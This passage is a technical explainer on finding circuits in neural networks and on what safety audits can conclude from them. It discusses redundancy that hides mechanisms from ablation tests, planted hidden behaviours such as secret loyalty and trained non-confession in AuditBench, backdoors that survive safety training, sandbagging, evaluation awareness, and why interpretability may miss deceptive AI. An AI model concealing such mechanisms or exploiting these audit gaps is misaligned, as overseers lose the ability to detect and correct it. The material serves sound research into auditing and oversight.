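The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image, in the other three networks. Each circuit covered three images and their immediate neighbourhoods. A comparison run used the same greedy search but checked agreement only on the three images themselves. The table shows how often the circuits from this sampling-based search were input-robust.

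| Network and task | Components | Sampling: circuit size | Sampling: robust | Verified: circuit size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (guiding an aircraft on the ground) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

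The verified circuits were all robust. This was guaranteed, because the search deletes a component only after the verifier proves that it can be removed. These circuits had only slightly more components than those from the sampling-based search, which took less than a third of a second. The paper lists 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers add up to 34.

A circuit that fails the robustness test may still give the right answer, because it fails whenever its logit for that answer can differ from the model's by more than the tolerance, which was 2 for digits. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the right digit to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampling-based digit circuits passed.

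The results for patching robustness were similar. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation were patching-robust in 33% to 63% of the cases that the verifier could decide. It timed out on 31% of the CIFAR-10 circuits, so those figures are less certain. The verified searches took 3 to 90 minutes, and the CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, which hardly simplifies the network.

Wider ranges also make circuits larger. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.05 on the digit network increased the average size of a verified circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The minimality experiments used 50 individual digit images, each of which took thousands of verifier runs. Some of the greedy circuits matched the lower bound on size, so if monotonicity holds, no smaller faithful circuit exists for those images.

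### Why a minimal circuit can leave out a duplicate

Suppose A and B in the OR pair always detect the same signal. With B fixed at 0, a circuit containing only A matches the model on every input and is minimal in all four senses, while the circuit with both inputs is minimal in none. A minimality guarantee therefore favours the incomplete circuit, as does the minimality test of Shi and colleagues.

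The XOR network has two faithful circuits, $v_1$ alone and $v_2$ together with $v_4$, but it is a less suitable example because removing $v_1$ from the full network makes the output always 0. The second circuit reproduces the network's original output only if $v_3$ and $v_5$ are removed as well.

Patching robustness can reveal a duplicate if the range is wide enough. On an input without the signal, A is 0 and the model outputs 0. If B receives its value from an input with the signal, the circuit outputs 1 and fails, so the search has to keep B. In the experiments, however, the range contained only nearly identical versions of the same image, and an important signal is unlikely to switch on or off among these. Even a wide range would not reveal a dormant backup, which outputs 0 on every input as long as the primary component works. It also would not reveal a pair of cancelling routes, because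 both would receive their values from the same input and still cancel.

The blocking sets are more informative about redundancy than the minimal circuit. In the OR pair, A and B form a blocking set only together, as do a primary component and its dormant backup. A blocking set of two or three components is therefore a sign of redundancy if none of them blocks the behaviour without the others, although they could also be making small contributions that exceed the tolerance only in total. Hadad and colleagues use these sets only to find small circuits, but someone looking for duplicates could examine them directly.

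### A different guarantee for GPT-2 small

Verifiers can handle moderately large image networks, but Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do obtain a guarantee for circuits in GPT-2 small, but it concerns the stability of the search. They prove that the circuit would stay the same if someone changed a few of the prompts:

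1. Create 1,000 smaller sets of prompts by deleting each prompt with probability $p$.
2. Run an ordinary search, such as EAP-IG, on each set.
3. Include an edge if more than a share $\tau$ of the searches found it, and exclude it if more than that share did not. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude an edge hold for every set of prompts that differs from the original by at most $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

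$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings for most of the image experiments, $r$ is only 1. Larger sets of prompts allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues report values of $r$ up to 59.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On the IOI task, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, whereas ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. On the greater-than task, the figures were 1% and 4%. Because the searches can share most of their computation, the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as one search.

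Like a majority vote over repeated searches, this procedure can discard interchangeable parts. If the search finds A on half the sets of prompts and B on the other half, the certified circuit contains neither. Anani and colleagues think the edges and neurons on which their method abstains are often spurious, and their pictures of what such neurons respond to in image networks support this. But the method would also abstain on interchangeable parts, so the abstentions are a good place to look for duplicates. Anani and colleagues also warn against mistaking a certified circuit for a complete account of the model's behaviour.

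### Which questions are computationally hard

Some obstacles would remain even with faster verifiers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the time needed to answer questions about circuits grows with network size. It analyzes multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results also matter for neuron-level searches in language models.

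In the table, "polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Computer scientists know no polynomial algorithm for NP-hard problems, and most believe none exists. NP-complete, coNP-complete and #P-complete problems are at least this hard in practice. A sufficient circuit reproduces the model's output on its own.

| Question | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
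|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Which circuit is quasi-minimal? | Polynomial | Unknown |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
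| Does the output survive every ablation of up to $k$ neurons from a set $H$? | coNP-complete, but feasible if $H$ is small | coNP-hard, but feasible if $H$ and the number of inputs are small |

The hard problems stay hard in shallow networks, and approximation doesn't help much. Adolfi and colleagues rule out three kinds of efficient algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient circuit, the smallest set to ablate or the smallest overlapping set: those that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, those that get as close as desired in exchange for more time, and those that are right with high probability. These results leave open whether an efficient algorithm could stay within some fixed multiple of the smallest size.

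Two of the questions bear directly on redundancy. One is about sets that overlap every sufficient circuit. For the OR pair, such a set must contain both A and B, so it includes the duplicate that a minimal circuit omits. It works as a blocking set, and finding a small one is NP-hard. The other question, about surviving ablations, is a test of redundancy within a chosen set $H$. Testing every subset is feasible for 20 neurons, which have about a million subsets, but not for 144, which have about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

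ACDC runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues consider it unlikely to solve the harder problems. They argue that it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many surplus components. This, they argue, helps explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

Their results describe the worst case, and a particular trained network could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are generally easy, given the mixed record of existing search methods. But researchers can still solve some NP-complete problems in practice by translating them into logic problems for which good solvers exist. Hadad and colleagues used such a solver to find the smallest set of components that overlaps every one of their blocking sets.

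### The arithmetic of exhaustive search

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so a researcher might hope to test every combination. The table assumes 100 tests per second.

| Heads removed together | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | Under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 81 minutes |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 2 days |
| 8 | About 3.8 trillion | About 1,200 years |

Testing all pairs and triples is therefore easy, but nobody knows in advance whether they are enough. The theorem by Mazaheri and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it requires more simultaneous interventions than there are parallel paths.

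Testing a random sample of sets takes less compute than testing them all, but it proves little. Suppose a researcher removes 3,000 random sets of eight heads, one set at a time, and none has an effect. If a share $q$ of all such sets had an effect, the chance that the sample included none of them would be $(1-q)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.1%. The researcher can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the sets have an effect, but that could still be nearly 4 billion of the 3.8 trillion possible sets.

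How much this matters depends on the size of the redundant group. Any particular pair of heads is in 0.27% of the sets of eight, so 3,000 random sets almost certainly include it. A particular group of three is in only 0.011% of them, so 3,000 sets have a 71% chance of missing it. For a particular group of four, the chance is 99%. Even when a set includes the whole group, the other heads in the set may hide its effect. Larger sets would include more groups but do more unrelated damage. AtP*'s statistical bound also uses random subsets, but it assumes that effects are nearly additive, which is false for redundant components.

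### Narrowing the search

Knowing the primary components reduces the number of tests most. Once a researcher has identified the three name movers, testing each of the other 141 heads as a possible backup takes 141 joint ablations instead of 17 million, and testing every pair takes 9,870. But redundancy can also hide the primary components, which makes them difficult to find.

A researcher can use a model's weights to identify candidate components before any ablation. If the alignment measure used by Ahmad and colleagues reduced the candidates to 20 components, testing every subset would take about three hours at 100 tests per second. The result would be exhaustive for those 20 on the chosen prompts, but it would not cover components the measure missed. The measure can also produce false candidates, because components with aligned weights may never interact on real text.

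A more radical approach is to train models with far fewer connections to check. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They learned a mask to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. At equal performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that zero weights guarantee that most components do not interact directly.

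This makes it practical to check the parts of the network connected to a circuit. One of the circuits determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A researcher could inspect the other 32 one at a time. This would not reveal a duplicate that isn't connected to the circuit, but Gao and colleagues also ablated their circuits in the full model and found that performance fell sharply. A separate duplicate that was fully active, or could take over completely, would have prevented this drop.

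Sparse training does not eliminate redundancy. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, Gao and colleagues removed some apparently redundant components by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They thought the redundancy was probably harmless, but the simplified circuit omits some of the components that help count the brackets. The six channels they describe have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the components they left out have another 1,217.

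Later studies disagree on how far to trust these circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But a replication of the original study, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect how the models compute their answers.

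The other limitation is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' internal values. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. This shows that the two signals correspond, but the ordinary model could still contain a duplicate signal with no counterpart in the sparse one.

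## What a safety audit can conclude from a circuit

A safety audit examines a model for dangerous or unintended behaviour, usually before its developer releases it. An auditor might use circuit discovery to claim that the model contains a mechanism for some behaviour (presence), that it contains no such mechanism or no further one (absence), or that ablating or editing the circuit has removed the mechanism (removal). Any parts of the mechanism missing from the circuit do little to weaken a presence claim, but they can make an absence or removal claim false.

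| Claim | What has to hold | Missed duplicate | Missed backup | Cancelling routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The intervention works through the named components | Claim stands | Claim stands | Claim stands if the auditor tested a route separately |
| Absence | Any such mechanism would have shown an effect in the tests | May be false | May be false | May be false |
| Removal | Nothing left in the model can produce the behaviour | May be false | May be false | May be false if a remaining route is only being offset |

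### Presence

If a circuit reproduces a behaviour while everything outside it is ablated, the model contains parts that can produce that behaviour. Finding a duplicate circuit later would not change this conclusion. When the evidence comes from patching the full model, the auditor must also assume that the patch did not activate another pathway, a condition that Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity.

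A circuit that can produce a behaviour may not be the one that produces it in normal use. In the dormant-backup example, Edge Pruning may return a circuit containing only the backup, which outputs nothing in the intact network. An auditor also has to measure what a circuit contributes in the intact model before claiming that it is active. If the capability is dangerous, though, showing that the circuit can produce it may be reason enough to act.

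Auditors also need to rule out general damage. In their November 2026 survey of interpretability for safety, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size and measuring its specificity:

$$\text{Specificity}(S, B) = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

Here $s(S,B)$ is the average effect of ablating components $S$ on behaviour $B$, and the sum covers $B$ and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation lowers the score for harmful answers by 0.6 and the scores for two control tasks by 0.1 each, the specificity is 0.75. Redundancy inflates this number when the control tasks have backups and the harmful behaviour doesn't.

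A claim that a network has learned something can also remain true when the explanation that came with it proves incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Later researchers judged the first two accounts incomplete, but the networks had still learned the operations.

### Absence

Circuit discovery is poorly suited to showing that a model lacks a mechanism, such as one for deception, because it works by tracing a behaviour the model has shown. If the model never deceives anyone on the auditor's prompts, there is no deception to trace. If it does, the auditor already knows that a mechanism exists and can only ask whether there is another.

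If an auditor can name a harmful answer in advance, a search can track its logit even when the model doesn't give that answer. This matters because the behaviour may be absent only because one route cancels another. Barez and colleagues cite work arguing that safety training often suppresses a model's existing capabilities without removing them, and that later training on unrelated tasks can bring them back. Suppose one route raises a harmful answer's logit by 4 and safety training adds another that lowers it by 4. The output then looks like that of a model with neither route. Ablating either route alone would reveal the cancellation, but patching a source that feeds both would not.

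Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state how much of the model they examined. In their example, the auditor reports finding no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claiming that none exists. That wording is much better, but a redundant mechanism is especially likely to be in the 90% that the auditor skipped, because dormant backups and the inputs of an OR pair score zero under EAP.

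An audit report should give the largest number of components that the auditor ablated together, because even if ablating every set of up to $k$ components has no effect, the network could still contain $k+1$ interchangeable components.

Mixture-of-experts layers, which many language models use, add another kind of dormant part. Each layer contains from 8 to more than 256 small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If an expert is selected on neither the clean nor the corrupted prompt, it outputs nothing in either run, so noising and denoising both miss it. Barez and colleagues also point out that patching one of these layers can change which experts later layers select. The measured effect may then include contributions from experts that were idle in both original runs.

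### Removal

Removal looks easier to check because the auditor can test the altered model. If a duplicate keeps working or a backup takes over, the behaviour persists on the test prompts, which disproves the claim that it was removed. Researchers discovered this way that GPT-2 small could still work without its name movers.

A removal claim is more dangerous when the behaviour disappears from the test prompts but part of the mechanism survives. Suppose component $S_1$ detects a harmful request in English, and components A and B can each produce the harmful answer when $S_1$ is active. The auditor finds a circuit containing only $S_1$ and A. Removing both stops the behaviour on English prompts but leaves B intact. If another component, $S_2$, detects the same request in French and also feeds B, the altered model will still give the harmful answer to French prompts. A completeness test that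 removed only A would have revealed B.

Barez and colleagues give a similar warning. Their example of false confidence is a report that a deception circuit is completely gone, even though a backup pathway emerged after its removal. They class this as a current risk.

Further training can also test whether a behaviour has been removed. According to one survey, conventional methods of making a model forget something, such as fine-tuning on negative examples or pruning neurons, often suppress a concept that the model can later relearn. By contrast, some 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers had filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such material. An auditor could support a claim of removal by reporting how much training it takes to restore the behaviour and how much it takes to teach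 it to a model that never learned it.

### How developers use interpretability in audits

Anthropic's 2026 documents describe several uses of interpretability, but their main conclusions do not appear to depend on circuits. In its February alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with three tools: activation oracles (models that describe another model's internal values in words), sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs. Attribution graphs are the closest to circuits because they trace how features influence one another and the output.

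Researchers usually build these graphs from a more readable replacement model that imitates the original. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can give the same output through different computations. Failing to find a mechanism in the replacement therefore does not show that the original lacks it.

In April, Anthropic monitored internal activations on a large scale during the training of Claude Mythos Preview and studied the representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of these methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "security bypass" and "strategic manipulation", and gradient attribution identified the causally important ones. This approach is useful for showing that a mechanism is present but weaker for showing that one is absent,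 because gradients can miss redundant features and one layer does not show the whole computation.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers the analyses of model internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. The main alignment findings in its summary come from automated behavioural audits, monitoring of internal use and outside testing. In one of these findings, Anthropic reports only that its monitoring did not find any sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or long-horizon strategic deception. It does not claim that the model is incapable of either.

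Interpretability tools produced a more prominent figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An investigator used them to review transcripts from the behavioural audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a specific choice. The judge gave 43% of transcripts such a score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure does not show how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Researchers could measure this by suppressing the internal state and checking how often the model chose differently.

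Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the broadest absence claim, judging it very unlikely that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Four arguments support this judgement, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the models' own training processes, and the alignment assessment. Each argument on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

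Combining results from several interpretability tools into a stronger conclusion is reasonable to the extent that the tools would fail for different reasons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the problem of shared failures in another assessment. The evaluators there came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. Interpretability tools that all rely on single-component effects would have the same weakness.

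Outside evaluators may not be able to check a circuit. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used API access and some information from Anthropic to assess how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. An ordinary API lets a tester send prompts and read answers, but not ablate attention heads. To audit a circuit, an outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals or a way to request particular ablations.

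Legal compliance does not necessarily involve evidence from circuits. Anthropic's compliance framework covers regimes including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the September system card, the framework documents protocols for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and Anthropic engages external evaluators under it. That description mentions no requirement for circuits or any other interpretability method.

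### A test with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often different tools uncover a hidden behaviour. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

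An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied text fragments for the target model to continue.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools that used model internals, including activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors (which push a model's internal values in a chosen direction), but they did not test circuit discovery. For models trained on documents and given the milder of two kinds of training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained on conversations. A tool could also produce informative output without helping the agent, which might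 use the tool too little or fail to turn the evidence into a guess.

Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the experiment measures how often an audit finds something that is there. This also determines how reassuring it is to find nothing. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that a model is as likely as not to have a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a hidden behaviour is

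$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.42}{0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.5} \approx 0.30$$

The search has lowered the probability from 50% to only 30%. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because the benchmark allowed ten guesses and a judge who knew the answer checked them. Researchers could do the same calculation for circuits if they measured how often circuit searches find duplicates and backups planted in models.

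For auditing a model, the survey by Barez and colleagues recommends behavioural evaluation, automated auditing pipelines and probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal values. It recommends circuit discovery instead for monitoring a model in use and for checking whether its stated reasoning matches its computation.

Redundancy is less of a problem for probes because they do not rely on ablation. A signal that the model stores in two places is just as readable as one stored once. The survey cites probes that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, whether a planted backdoor was active in models whose backdoor had survived safety training. But a probe does not show that the model uses the information, and it cannot detect a backup that is inactive.

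### How much assurance to expect

People who expect interpretability to provide strong assurance argue that a deceptive model can give evaluators the answers they want, but that faking its internal computation would be much harder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) attributes a version of this argument to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who presented interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once held the stronger view that interpretability was the only realistic path.

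Nanda now rejects both views because interpretability has problems as deep as those of behavioural tests, including the inherent error of its best tools. Nanda also doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin summarises the change of mind by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of protection among several, because its mistakes should differ from those of other methods.

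Barez and colleagues consider full mechanistic understanding the most appropriate aim for researchers who want to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term. However, they note that results from this work still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and they also recommend combining interpretability with other safeguards.

In the discussion under Nanda's essay, one reader suggests a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no deception circuit. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where such a circuit might be. Running only a known circuit would likewise make its completeness unnecessary, because any duplicate outside it would not run. But the understood part would have to do all the model's useful work, and another reader replies that existing explanations account for no more than about 20% to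 50% of the small parts they cover. Some circuits come much closer to the full model on a single task, but replacing the model would require matching it on every task.

The evidence on redundancy supports Nanda's position on absence claims, even for a model that isn't deceptive. Presence claims deserve more confidence, and treating all three kinds of claim alike would undervalue presence claims. Lin and Liu's proposal that researchers declare their assumptions is compatible with either position. Declaring assumptions lets a reader see which claim the evidence supports, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

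### An audit statement, overstated and restated

Barez and colleagues describe a medical model that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then drops the advice when the patient insists that it was only stress. Suppose an auditor has looked for a circuit behind this behaviour. The statements and figures below are invented. An overconfident report might read:

> We identified the circuit responsible for the model giving in to patients. It consists of 12 attention heads and is 93% faithful. We found no other such circuit. Removing the 12 heads eliminates the behaviour.

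A more careful report on the same model would take a few more tests and a longer statement:

> We tested the final release version, which has 384 attention heads. On 400 English prompts from eight templates, the model withdrew correct medical advice after one objection 62% of the time. We searched with EAP-IG, using replacement values from matching prompts without an objection, and found 12 heads. With all other heads ablated in the same way, these reproduced 93% of the model's average preference for withdrawing the advice, though the figure ranged from 70% to 120% for the middle half of the prompts. The 12 heads can therefore produce most of the behaviour on prompts like these. To look for backups, we removed the four heads nearest the output and ablated each of the other 380 heads, alone and in pairs. Two heads outside the circuit mattered only after the removal, so we added them. We did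 not test larger sets or ablate MLP layers, so a group of three or more interchangeable heads, or a backup in an MLP layer, could remain. With all 14 heads ablated, the model never withdrew its advice on 400 new prompts from the same templates, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. When the patient objected twice, it still withdrew the advice on 31 of 200 prompts. Ablating 14 random heads had almost no effect. We conclude that ablating the 14 heads greatly reduces the behaviour after a single objection, but we do not claim that it removes the behaviour. We did not test other languages or further training.

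The presence claim holds almost unchanged, except that "the circuit responsible" becomes a set of heads that can produce most of the behaviour. The absence claim narrows to a list of what the auditor tested and what could still be there. The removal claim does not hold for the prompts with two objections. The second objection may reach the output through components that the first does not use, as with the French request, or a backup may need a stronger signal.

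Most of the additional work takes little time. Testing all 72,010 pairs of the 380 heads would take 12 minutes at 100 tests per second. The roughly 9 million triples would take about 25 hours, so the auditor could reasonably have tested them too. The clearest evidence that the original report was wrong came from testing the prompts with two objections, which required no interpretability. A developer could use the 14 heads to decide what to edit, but would still need to test the edited model's answers and keep monitoring them after release.
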